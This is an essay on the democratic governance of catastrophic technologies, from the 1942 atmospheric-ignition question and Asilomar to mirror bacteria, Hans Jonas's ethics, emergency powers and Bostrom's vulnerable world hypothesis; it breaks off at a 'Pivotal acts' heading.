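In July 1942 a group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might heat the air and spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen, and the work continued. The first bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Few people outside the project knew the project existed, and even fewer knew that anyone had asked whether the bomb could end life on Earth.

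Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret report of August 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. For each temperature T they compared two quantities:

S(T) = energy lost through radiation / energy gained from fusion.

If S is greater than 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it and the reaction dies out. S stayed above 1 even when they assumed an implausibly high reaction rate for nitrogen. Its lowest value was only about 1.6, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to the temperature at which S fell that low. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

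A calculation like this can show that a risk is small, but not how small it has to be. According to Arthur Compton, who had directed part of the project, in a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, the physicists would stop if the chance of catastrophe exceeded about three in a million. Bethe later denied that there had been any such probability, since he considered ignition impossible. If the threshold was real, it was remarkable for a few physicists to choose it. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so a chance of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, before counting anyone born later.

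The calculation might also have contained a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that the probability of a disaster X depends on whether the argument A for its improbability is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at three in a million, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and the risk is really one in 100. The total risk is about 13 in a million, most of it from the possible flaw. Bomb physicists have made serious mistakes. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute little. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

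### Asilomar and the Cambridge board

Biologists were much more open about their doubts. By the early 1970s they could join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that the bacteria might spread disease or cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments. About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California the following February. They agreed that a few experiments should remain off limits, but that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, for example by using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab.

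The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound researchers who took federal money but not private companies. The NIH relaxed them over the next few years as the feared harms did not appear. The Asilomar recommendations were therefore probably too cautious, but biologists could correct that mistake.

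People in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had no part in the agreement, although Harvard was planning a special laboratory for the work in their city. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5 to 4 in July 1976 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also decided to set up a review board. The Harvard Crimson reported that the city manager chose nine "laymen", though later accounts say the board had seven or eight members. The members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a doctor certified in infectious diseases. According to Cambridge Day, none had done biological research.

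The board worked much like a jury, hearing scientists argue both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* counts 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council made almost all the recommendations law in February, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, the best-known opponent, voted in favour.

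Although the board largely agreed with the scientists after a delay of seven months, its agreement meant more than a consultation would have, because the board could have recommended a ban and the council could have imposed one. The city's rules also protected people whom the federal guidelines had treated less carefully, by putting representatives of laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the research and requiring safety training for workers. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, add that the biotechnology company Biogen later chose Cambridge for a pilot plant because its rules were clear and consistent. Harvard and MIT would have attracted such companies to the city anyway, but the rules evidently did not drive them away.

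The board's authority was narrow, however. The city had asked it whether the research might harm public health within Cambridge. An escaped bacterium could have spread to neighbouring towns, which had no say.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses mainly one form of each. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Chemists can make mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA, some of which are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror cell, and most experts think it would take 10 to 30 years.

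In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Engineers could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but it might evolve around this safeguard, or someone else could remove it. The benefits would be small, because chemists can make mirror drugs without mirror cells.

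The group had less reason than most to exaggerate, because some of its members had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. Zimmer (2024) reported in the New York Times that the biologist Kevin Esvelt took his concerns to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks. The foundation brought the mirror-cell researchers together with immunologists, ecologists and others, who spent weeks looking for a flaw in the argument. They found none, and Kate Adamala and her colleagues dropped their work on mirror cells.

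Adamala and colleagues recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria "not be permitted", and invited governments, industry, civil society and the public to discuss what to do. Most of those who have joined since are specialists or officials. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, and *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026*, a biosecurity newsletter, describe several of them, and Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes another:

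| Who | What they have done | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Several American funders | Refused to fund attempts to create mirror life | Work that needs their money |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium | Nothing directly |
| An American and a Chinese arms-control organization | Jointly called for national and international rules | Nothing directly |
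| The British government | Committed itself to identifying and reducing the risks | Work in Britain, if it legislates |
| An international group led by four scientific and policy figures | Began preparing policy recommendations | Nothing directly |

The newsletter also lists explanatory articles by the World Health Organization and the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. Much of this activity depends on one organization, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. It provides the Carnegie group's secretariat, asked the National Academies for a workshop, and supported a workshop in Washington in October 2025 that Gillum and his co-organizers ran. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a discussion in Geneva, links the recent campaign to philanthropies concerned with existential risk. This is a reason to want people with other interests involved, though it does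 not make the warning wrong.

At the Washington workshop, organizers polled about 125 participants, many of them university biosafety staff or federal officials. Asked whether to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 27 per cent said yes, 31 per cent said no and 42 per cent were unsure. Yet 80 per cent thought governments should already be considering regulation. Participants had volunteered to attend and few had studied mirror biology closely, so the poll is weak evidence about the biological risk. But it does show that even the professionals who would enforce the 38 scientists' recommendation were far from agreeing on it.

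Nearly two years after the warning, the public had hardly begun to take part. In July 2026, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found that awareness was still limited outside specialist circles and that governments had yet to set out policy responses. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) was still introducing the basic idea to officials who might come across it in a briefing.

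### The case for leaving it to specialists

Researchers can stop their own work immediately. Berg's group interrupted the riskiest recombinant DNA experiments with a letter, whereas the federal guidelines took almost two more years. Adamala could abandon her project without waiting for a law. Specialists are also often the only people who know of a reason to stop, as in Teller's case in 1942.

The need for secrecy is another reason to keep some decisions within a small group. A public debate about the atomic bomb would have told Germany and Japan what the Americans were building. A detailed public discussion of how to make a dangerous microbe could help someone make it. But secrecy also keeps out people who might find a mistake. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that secrecy about mirror life would be unworkable, because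 the materials and skills exist in many countries, and dangerous, because rivals might suspect one another of building weapons. It recommends openness and early cooperation with China.

Finally, voting cannot change the answers to some questions, such as how easily nitrogen burns. The Cambridge board reached a sensible verdict partly because its members spent 75 hours listening to experts, which few voters could do.

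These arguments support restraint much more strongly than going ahead, because scientists need someone's permission to endanger other people but hardly need the public's permission to give up their own experiments. Biologists who decline to build a mirror cell give up little and can still build one later, whereas the physicists who tested the atomic bomb exposed everyone to whatever risk remained.

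Restraint becomes a public matter when scientists want it to apply to others. The proposals of Adamala and colleagues include considering new laws and systems for monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components. Such laws would restrict chemists who disagree, and only a government can enforce them. Voluntary restraint does not stop a laboratory that rejects the warning, even if the warning is well-founded.

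### Who chooses the questions

Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha object that experts also decide which questions to ask. In 2015, when some biologists wanted to repeat the Asilomar approach for gene editing, their article *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that Asilomar was a poor model. Its organizers had set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings to concentrate on laboratory accidents. They had little to say about deliberately releasing modified organisms, which became the main dispute once companies started planting engineered crops. Taylor and Dewsbury (2019), in *Barriers to inclusive deliberation and democratic governance of genetic technologies*, find the same narrow definitions of risk in later debates on gene editing.

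A defender of Asilomar could reply that the meeting lasted less than four days and would probably have reached no agreement if it had tried to cover every issue. Narrow questions can be useful when a decision is urgent, but they cause problems when others treat the answer as a judgment on the whole technology. Adding lay people does not solve this by itself, since the Cambridge board also worked on a question that somebody else had chosen.

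Jasanoff's remedy is a set of practices she calls "technologies of humility". She contrasts them with methods such as formal risk assessment, which are precise about the dangers analysts already recognise but tend to leave out the rest. *Technologies of Humility* names four subjects for discussion, all of which apply to mirror life: framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. They correspond roughly to asking what a project is for, who will be hurt, who benefits and how anyone can know.

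The 2024 warning is mainly about whether mirror organisms would be dangerous. A public discussion might first ask why anybody wanted them. Ireland recounts that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that aimed to design and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Taxpayers might have asked then what the cells were for. They might also care more about mirror drugs than about an organism that does not exist. If so, rules that accidentally block the drugs would be a serious loss to them.

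Vulnerability depends on more than biology. Adamala and colleagues examined how immune systems might fail, and from this we can infer that almost everyone could catch an infection, but not who would suffer first or recover least. Technicians would be closest to an accident, and a farmer who lives on one crop would have less to fall back on than a country that can import food. If companies developed resistant crops, wealthy farmers would probably get them sooner.

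Mirror drugs would at first benefit mainly the companies that sell them and the patients who can afford them, whereas an escaped bacterium could affect every country. A participant at the Geneva meeting asked how the rest of the world could hold countries to account if only twelve could afford the research and those twelve set the red lines themselves. Two panellists pointed to the Montreal Protocol, which lasted because countries broadly benefited from it. That example is encouraging, but a secret laboratory would be harder to detect than ozone-destroying gases, which scientists can measure in the air.

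Researchers disagree about the fourth subject, learning. Gillum and colleagues propose "evidence gates", scientific milestones that would trigger a fresh review before research continued. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues reply that adapting the rules along the way gives little protection, because there are few reliable warning signs and by the first successful experiment it might already be too late. Both could be right about different stages. A gate placed after the first living mirror cell would be useless, but scientists can test whether immune systems respond to mirror molecules without making anything that reproduces, and a review could follow the results. A review could also come before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, the machinery that would let a cell build mirror proteins.

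These questions probably would not reverse the scientists' conclusion, since hardly anyone would gain much from a mirror bacterium. They matter more for deciding where to draw the line. Ireland quotes the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes but acknowledges that others want them for manufacturing drugs. Choosing between those positions means weighing medical benefits against a small chance of disaster, and biologists have no special authority to do that for everyone.

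### Technology assessment

Some legislatures have tried to combine expert knowledge with public judgment before a crisis. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw it, and its staff consulted panels of specialists and interested groups. It usually set out several policy options instead of recommending one, so elected politicians still had to choose between them. In 1983 it reported that there was little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. Unions had also campaigned against the tests, so the report was at most one cause of the ban. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, after it had produced about 750 studies.

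Ordinary citizens had a small role in that system. Denmark gave them a larger one through the Danish Board of Technology, which dates from 1986, according to Participedia's *The Danish Board of Technology Foundation* (2010). In its consensus conferences, 12 to 16 lay people spent two weekends preparing and then questioned experts in public. They discussed the answers among themselves and wrote a report they could all accept. Unlike the Cambridge board, they could help choose the questions, which meets part of Jasanoff's objection. Today's larger citizens' assemblies developed partly from this format.

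The conferences seem to have influenced some decisions. After a 1987 conference on gene technology, the Danish parliament decided not to fund genetic engineering of animals under a research programme. The timing suggests that the panel mattered, though parliament might have refused anyway. Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of parliament for *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* and concluded that public participation should support existing decision-making rather than replace it. A panel of 16 could inform a vote on an irreversible technology, but its members had not been elected to make the decision.

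Lay panels also depend on the experts they question. At a 1995 conference on gene therapy, experts told the panel that patents could not cover medical treatments. European law did exclude methods of treatment from patents, but it allowed patents on the products used in them, which matters a great deal to the price of a therapy. A panel is unlikely to notice such a gap unless another expert points it out, so the choice of witnesses can shape its conclusions almost as much as the choice of members. The Danish state later withdrew the board's funding, and the board has been an independent foundation since 2012.

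## Was Hans Jonas right to doubt that democracies can govern dangerous technology?

The philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) doubted technology assessment's assumption that voters and politicians will act on a warning once they understand it. He left Germany after the Nazis came to power, fought them in the British army, and learned on his return that they had murdered his mother at Auschwitz. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, in English 1984), he argued that modern technology requires a new ethics, and suggested that a tyranny might be better than a democracy at putting it into practice. The book made him famous in West Germany, where members of all parties cited him in parliament.

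### A duty to keep humanity going

Jonas had already set out much of the argument in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972). Earlier moral philosophers could assume that people's actions had mostly local effects. A farmer could wrong a neighbour, but could not damage the biosphere or harm people born a thousand years later. The effects of modern technology reach the whole planet, are often irreversible and add up over time. Each generation therefore acts in new conditions, for which past experience is a poor guide. People's power to act has also outgrown their ability to predict the results. Jonas concluded that ignorance of the final consequences is itself a reason for restraint.

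Jonas thought existing ethics could not supply a duty to protect humanity's future. Immanuel Kant had asked whether a person could consistently want everyone to act on the same principle. Jonas pointed out that a person can, without contradiction, want people to be happy now at the cost of humanity's later extinction. He proposed a further duty, to act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He addressed it mainly to governments, since few individuals can endanger humanity on their own.

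The word "genuine" makes the duty much more demanding. According to a review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas thought that if drugs or genetic engineering left our descendants perfectly content but without freedom, the absence of protest would be "the gravest accusation". His ethics therefore does not depend on what future people would agree to.

Jonas based the duty on the fact that living things have purposes, if only to stay alive, and held that being able to have purposes is good in itself. His clearest example was a newborn baby, whose helplessness obliges the adults around it to care for it. The example illustrates a duty to someone who exists, but it does not establish a duty to ensure that more people will exist. In an endnote that Dinneen (2014) discusses in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*, Jonas conceded that his basic axiom "exploits a spontaneous preference"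 for one of two logically possible views. Most people probably share the preference, so it is a reasonable starting point for public argument, but it is a weak basis for coercing anyone who does not.

### Fear as a way of discovering what matters

Jonas called his method the "heuristics of fear"; "heuristics" comes from the Greek word for discovering. People often learn what they value by imagining its loss. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, for example, drugs and conditioning keep almost everyone content. A reader who recoils from that society learns that she values something besides contentment, even if such a society is unlikely.

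We do not ordinarily fear for the distant future, because nobody alive now will share the fate of people born centuries later. Jonas therefore claimed that we have a duty to imagine their misfortunes and let ourselves be frightened. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, asks whether anyone can owe a feeling. We often say that people ought to be afraid because the danger is real, because fear would help them, or because a good person would feel it. Jonas also wanted people to produce the fear deliberately. Few of us can feel afraid on command, so this seems to conflict with the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

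Ferguson answers with Aristotle's view that fear comes from imagining a future evil, and that imagination is partly under our control. A driver who once nearly crashed at a junction can recall the near-crash whenever she approaches it. On this reading, people have a duty to try to imagine the evil rather than to feel afraid.

This makes the duty coherent, but Ferguson doubts that Jonas showed that fear is necessary. Some people may respond to a reasoned argument without being frightened. Jonas also did not explain whether a child owes as much fear as a government minister. Fear can lead to despair or denial as well as action. Research on climate messages is inconclusive. Coronel Tarancón (2023), in *La sabiduría del temor*, notes that many campaigners prefer hopeful messages because they expect apocalyptic ones to paralyse people, but also cites a 2016 study that found no evidence that messages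 about progress on carbon emissions work well.

### Fear as a rule for making decisions

Jonas also used fear to decide what to do. Because so much is at stake, he gave bad prognoses priority over good ones (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015, *The Heuristics of Fear*). In its strictest form, this rule forbids gambling with humanity's existence or essence.

Jonas's rule of always favouring the worse forecast needs more support than his method of imagining catastrophes to discover what people value. An imaginary catastrophe can reveal those values, but a government that bans a technology also makes people give up its benefits, so it needs some reason to think the catastrophe could really happen. Jonas acknowledged that what people fear most is not always what most deserves fear, and he called fear an "extremely useful first word" rather than the last. Yet his rule comes close to basing the decision on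 fear alone.

According to Dinneen, scholars generally credit Jonas with the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, although he never used the term. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed to a milder version of the principle, under which scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In *Laudatio*, a speech honouring Jonas, Spaemann (1987) defended a stronger version, which would require proof that a technology is harmless whenever it threatens large-scale, irreversible damage to life. Taken literally, this would stop almost every such technology, since no one can rule out every possible harm.

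The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. If regulators keep a drug off the market until its maker proves it harmless, patients it would have saved may die. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people focus on some dangers and overlook others.

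Jonas's strict rule avoids part of this objection because it covers only threats to humanity as a whole, but it fails when every option carries such a threat. Suppose that developing a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity, and that not developing it leaves a 1 in 500 chance of extinction from a plague it could have stopped. The rule forbids both choices. A sensible government would choose the smaller risk, but that requires comparing probabilities, which Jonas thought nobody could estimate reliably.

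The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when the rule applies. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If u(a, s) is the value of taking action a when the world turns out to be in state s, maximin selects the action with the largest value of

min over s of u(a, s).

This would be far too cautious for everyday life, since anyone who followed it would hardly dare to cross a road. Gardiner adapted conditions from John Rawls under which it is reasonable, and added that the feared outcomes must be realistic. Mirror bacteria meet his conditions much better than a gene drive against malaria does:

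| Condition | Mirror bacteria | Gene drive against malaria |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | Met | Met for effects on ecosystems |
| People care little about gains beyond what caution secures | Mostly met, as chemists can make mirror drugs without mirror cells | Not met, as success could save hundreds of thousands of lives a year |
| The incautious option could end unacceptably | Met | Disputed |
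| The feared outcome is realistic | Met, as far as specialists can tell | Depends on the drive and the species |

Sunstein objected that a rule with these conditions is almost trivial, because anybody would avoid a catastrophe if they had to give up practically nothing to do so. The history of mirror life suggests otherwise, since an American public agency funded work towards mirror cells years before scientists warned against them. The limited rule is therefore useful, but it doesn't resolve the hardest cases, where giving up a technology would also lead to many deaths. Someone also has to judge which catastrophes are realistic, and that takes at least a rough idea of their probability.

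### The tyranny and the noble lie

In his 1972 essay, Jonas complained that elected governments answer only to present interests, because "the non-existent has no lobby". By 1979 he feared a slow catastrophe caused by growing production, consumption and population. Avoiding it would require people in rich countries to live more frugally, and he doubted that they would do so voluntarily.

He then compared communist governments with capitalist democracies. Communist planners could in theory produce for need instead of profit, impose unpopular measures and appeal to a tradition of self-sacrifice. But Jonas found that in practice they pursued economic gain and worshipped technology much as capitalists did, and promised a utopia the planet could not support. He still thought that "a well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights" might cope better than liberal democracy.

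Jonas also considered whether leaders might have to deceive the public, as Plato had proposed with his "noble lie", a myth that would make citizens accept their places in an ideal city. Jonas called mass deception a dangerous game, but thought it might eventually be all that politics had to offer. Leaders might have to present a policy based on fear as one based on hope, or make society look more equal than it was. If people could not bear the truth, he wrote, "the good lie must do service". But he also wondered whether this underestimated people, and called it "the better hope" that the grim truth might inspire the many as well as the few.

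Critics have accused Jonas of eco-authoritarianism, the view that only an authoritarian government can prevent ecological disaster. The historian Richard Wolin wrote that Jonas flirted with "educational dictatorship", and the philosopher Karl Popper criticised him publicly on similar grounds. Dinneen replies that the passages are themselves exercises in the heuristics of fear. On this reading, Jonas described a tyranny so that readers would change their habits before one became necessary, just as he thought a prophet of doom speaks to be proved wrong. Jonas published his thoughts on deception in a book for the general public, which supports this reading because someone planning a secret lie would be unlikely to discuss it openly.

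Ferguson concludes that criticism did little to soften Jonas's position on democracy. In a 1985 lecture in Bonn, Jonas said that people may accept "a temporary absence of freedom" if their physical survival requires it. In his memoirs, he insisted that some limits on freedom would be essential and complained that anyone who questioned democracy's fitness for the future was suspected of supporting dictatorship.

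Both readings could be right, because Jonas may have hoped to prevent a tyranny and still believed that it would be justified if his warning failed. Dinneen's defence therefore clears him of wanting a dictatorship, but not of assuming that one could govern dangerous technology.

### Would rulers whom nobody can remove do better?

That assumption conflicts with Jonas's own case for restraint. He argued for caution because people lack the knowledge and wisdom to foresee what their technology will do, yet he imagined a tyranny with the right insights. Spaemann, who admired Jonas, was more careful. He said that a vote cannot change the conditions for human survival, but that people have to discuss them because nobody has privileged knowledge of them. He also favoured small projects because their consequences are easier to control and correct.

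Jonas's rule would also require us to consider the worst forecast for the tyranny, in which its rulers are wrong, hide their mistakes and stay in power permanently. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, argues that what Jonas wanted to preserve for later generations includes their ability to govern themselves, and that he should therefore have judged democracy less harshly. A permanent tyranny would destroy that ability, so Jonas's ban on gambling with the essence of humanity would also rule out relying on a tyrant's good intentions.

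Population policy offers a rough test of Jonas's doubt, since he counted population growth among the main dangers. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh showed in *Just One Child* (2008) how a missile scientist, Song Jian, helped persuade China's leaders to limit most couples to a single child. His team projected that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. When the one-child policy began in 1980, Chinese women were already having fewer than half as many children as in 1970, but the policy lasted until 2015, and officials forced many women to have abortions or be sterilised. In India, Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties and then sterilised about eight million people in 1976–77, many of them under pressure. Voters removed her government in March 1977, partly because of this campaign, and the next government gave up compulsion.

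Jonas would have been appalled, since he wrote of the "monstrous measures" that fanatics might use to reduce the population. But both governments acted on a frightening forecast, and only India's had to face an election. The comparison is imperfect because the two countries differed in many other ways.

Elections do less to correct a single irreversible act. Indian voters could stop further sterilisations, but they could not undo most of those already carried out. Criticism before the decision helps in such cases, but a government that deceives its public loses much of that too, because scientists who know only the official version cannot point out what is wrong with it.

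Jonas was right that future people have no votes, but they have none in a dictatorship either, and a dictator still has to satisfy the army or the ruling party today. Unelected governments can sometimes act faster. China, for example, has installed solar power faster than any democracy, though it has also kept building coal-fired power stations. Dennis Thompson's proposal for trustees who could delay a dangerous decision but not rule would be a more modest response to Jonas's worry.

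Jonas's account of fear also weakens his case for tyranny. Coronel Tarancón argues that only a scientifically realistic picture of ecological catastrophe will make people tolerate the authority needed to prevent it. If such a picture can persuade people to obey strict limits, it might also persuade them to vote for them. Ferguson reads Jonas as asking citizens to frighten themselves, rather than leaving this to lawgivers as Aristotle advised, and citizens who can do that have less need of a ruler to deceive them.

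## Does an emergency excuse acting without a democratic mandate?

Hans Jonas said that people might accept an absence of freedom in order to survive, but he specified that it should be temporary. Governments usually defend emergency powers as temporary too, and also as necessary and open to later judgment by parliament, the courts or voters. A government that closes schools during an epidemic can meet all three conditions. If it releases a gene drive instead, the effects will outlast the epidemic, and any later judgment will come too late to change them.

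### Rome, Locke and Schmitt

When an invasion or revolt threatened the Roman Republic, the Senate could ask a consul to name a dictator, who held sweeping powers for at most six months. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus was named dictator in 458 BC, defeated an invading army, and went back to his farm after 16 days. The dictator did not decide whether there was an emergency, and he could not extend his own term. These limits held for centuries but failed when Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and again when Julius Caesar took it for life in 44 BC.

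John Locke relied on judgment afterwards, instead of a fixed term, to limit emergency power. He held that rulers have a "prerogative" to act for the public good without legal permission, and sometimes against the law. For example, they may pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. The people then judge whether the act served them, and may resist a ruler who abuses the power if they have no court to appeal to.

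Locke's example of pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading shows that an emergency can justify an irreversible act. But the fire might have destroyed the house anyway, the town can compensate the owner, and builders can put up another house. The harm from a gene drive that crossed several borders would be much harder to repair or compensate for.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. He thought that no law could describe every emergency in advance, so someone had to be free to decide whether one existed and what to do about it. The Weimar constitution gave the president broad emergency powers, and President Hindenburg used them in February 1933, after a fire at the parliament building, to sign a decree suspending basic rights. It stayed in force until 1945. Schmitt was right that emergencies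 are hard to define, but this is a reason to limit what one person can do during them, especially if the effects would outlast that person's time in office.

### Safety as the foundation of legitimacy

A recent defence of emergency power comes from the political theorist Ross Mittiga. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, distinguishes two levels of legitimacy. A government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses power in ways that people find acceptable. Today that usually means respecting democracy and individual rights, but in other periods it meant having a ruler of the right family or religion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

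1. No government is legitimate unless it can protect its citizens' basic safety.
2. Democracy and rights cannot last long without that safety.
3. When the two levels conflict in a serious emergency, safety therefore takes priority.
4. Climate change is such an emergency, or may soon become one.
5. If democratic procedures or rights prevent the necessary action, a government may suspend them, and legitimacy may even require it to.

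Mittiga suggests that a government might restrict meat-eating, censor climate disinformation or bar people with ties to polluting industries from public office. It might also create a body that could overturn a referendum against a carbon tax. He limits this to cases where nothing milder would work, the measures have a reasonable chance of success, and they go no further than the crisis requires. He also presents the argument as a warning about what may happen if governments fail to prevent emergencies.

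The third step is the weakest. People have to be alive to vote, but it does not follow that every gain in safety is worth a loss of democracy. *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, a review of Mittiga's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, makes the related objection that every society lives with some crime and disorder, and that how much is acceptable seems to be a question for its citizens. The same is true of climate risk. A government that declares a level of risk intolerable has already decided a question of contingent legitimacy.

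Other critics doubt that suspending democracy would help. In a January 2025 exchange in the *Journal of Democracy*, Nomi Claire Lazar and Jeremy Wallace argued that authoritarianism is not the answer to climate change. In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), they rejected the charge that nobody held the position they were attacking. Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Our Common Enemy*, agreed with Lazar and Wallace's conclusion but gave less weight to the type of government, because fossil-fuel interests can capture policy in democracies and autocracies alike. *Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes* finds that autocracies' efforts on climate vary with their fossil-fuel wealth and the constraints on their rulers. ZNetwork's *Eco-authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy* blames Western inaction on a lack of real democracy.

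Mittiga replied in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* that current evidence does not show democracies doing better on climate. He now proposes activism and citizens' climate assemblies, which he thinks may require politics to become both more democratic and more authoritarian. But if neither kind of government reliably does better, his fifth step has little support, since suspending democracy has to have a reasonable chance of working.

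Even if the argument succeeds, it supports temporary measures much better than irreversible ones. Mittiga would suspend ordinary standards only until the threat had passed, after which people could again eat what they liked and vote on carbon taxes. They could not regain their choice over a release that nobody can undo. Foundational legitimacy, as he describes it, also depends on a government's ability to protect people in the future, so a government that undermines that ability may already lack it. On his account, people who cite a climate emergency as a reason to put cooling particles in the stratosphere would have to show that doing so would not leave later governments less able to keep people safe.

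In *Democratic majority principle in trouble?* (2020), Bangert looks for a more modest justification than Jonas's benevolent tyrant, who would bring new problems of legitimacy. Bangert suggests using the ethics of prudence, which concerns what serves people's own interests over time, to decide when a society may occasionally suspend majority rule. The overruled majority might later accept such reasons, as a person may be glad that a friend took away the car keys. But unlike the driver, who gets the keys back and can drive again, a majority that regained its power after an irreversible release would find the most important question already settled.

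### Preparing for an emergency before it comes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks some emergencies would leave no time to create the powers needed to survive them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example of a black ball, he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

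His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at stopping individuals and the world becomes far better at restraining governments. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

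Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. One in a million of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000. If each could destroy a city and police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, eight cities would still be destroyed. He therefore describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He also expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

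Surveillance at home would not help against a country that refused to adopt it. Bostrom concludes that some dangers would also require strong global governance, possibly through one superpower able to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. He does not recommend any of this overall, since he leaves aside most of the arguments against it.

Bostrom considers building the surveillance system in advance and keeping it on standby, because it would take years to build and there might be only days of warning. He admits this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests a design that works only if several independent parties give permission.

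If the system takes years to build, there is time for legislation, elections and treaties, which weakens the case for skipping a democratic mandate. An emergency might excuse switching the system on without a vote, but not building it without one. Switching it on could also be irreversible in practice. Bostrom notes that better means of social control could protect despots from rebellion, which Locke treated as the people's last remedy.

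In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to treating distant risks like immediate threats. An approaching army is visible and eventually goes away, but someone might draw a black ball at any time, so an emergency based on that possibility would never end. They also warn that powerful countries could present their own interests as those of humanity. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp add that measures against catastrophe can do more harm than good, and call for judging them more democratically. Bostrom could reply that he wants to stop only acts that nearly everyone condemns. But the cameras would also record everything else, and a later government could use them for other purposes.

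### Pivotal acts

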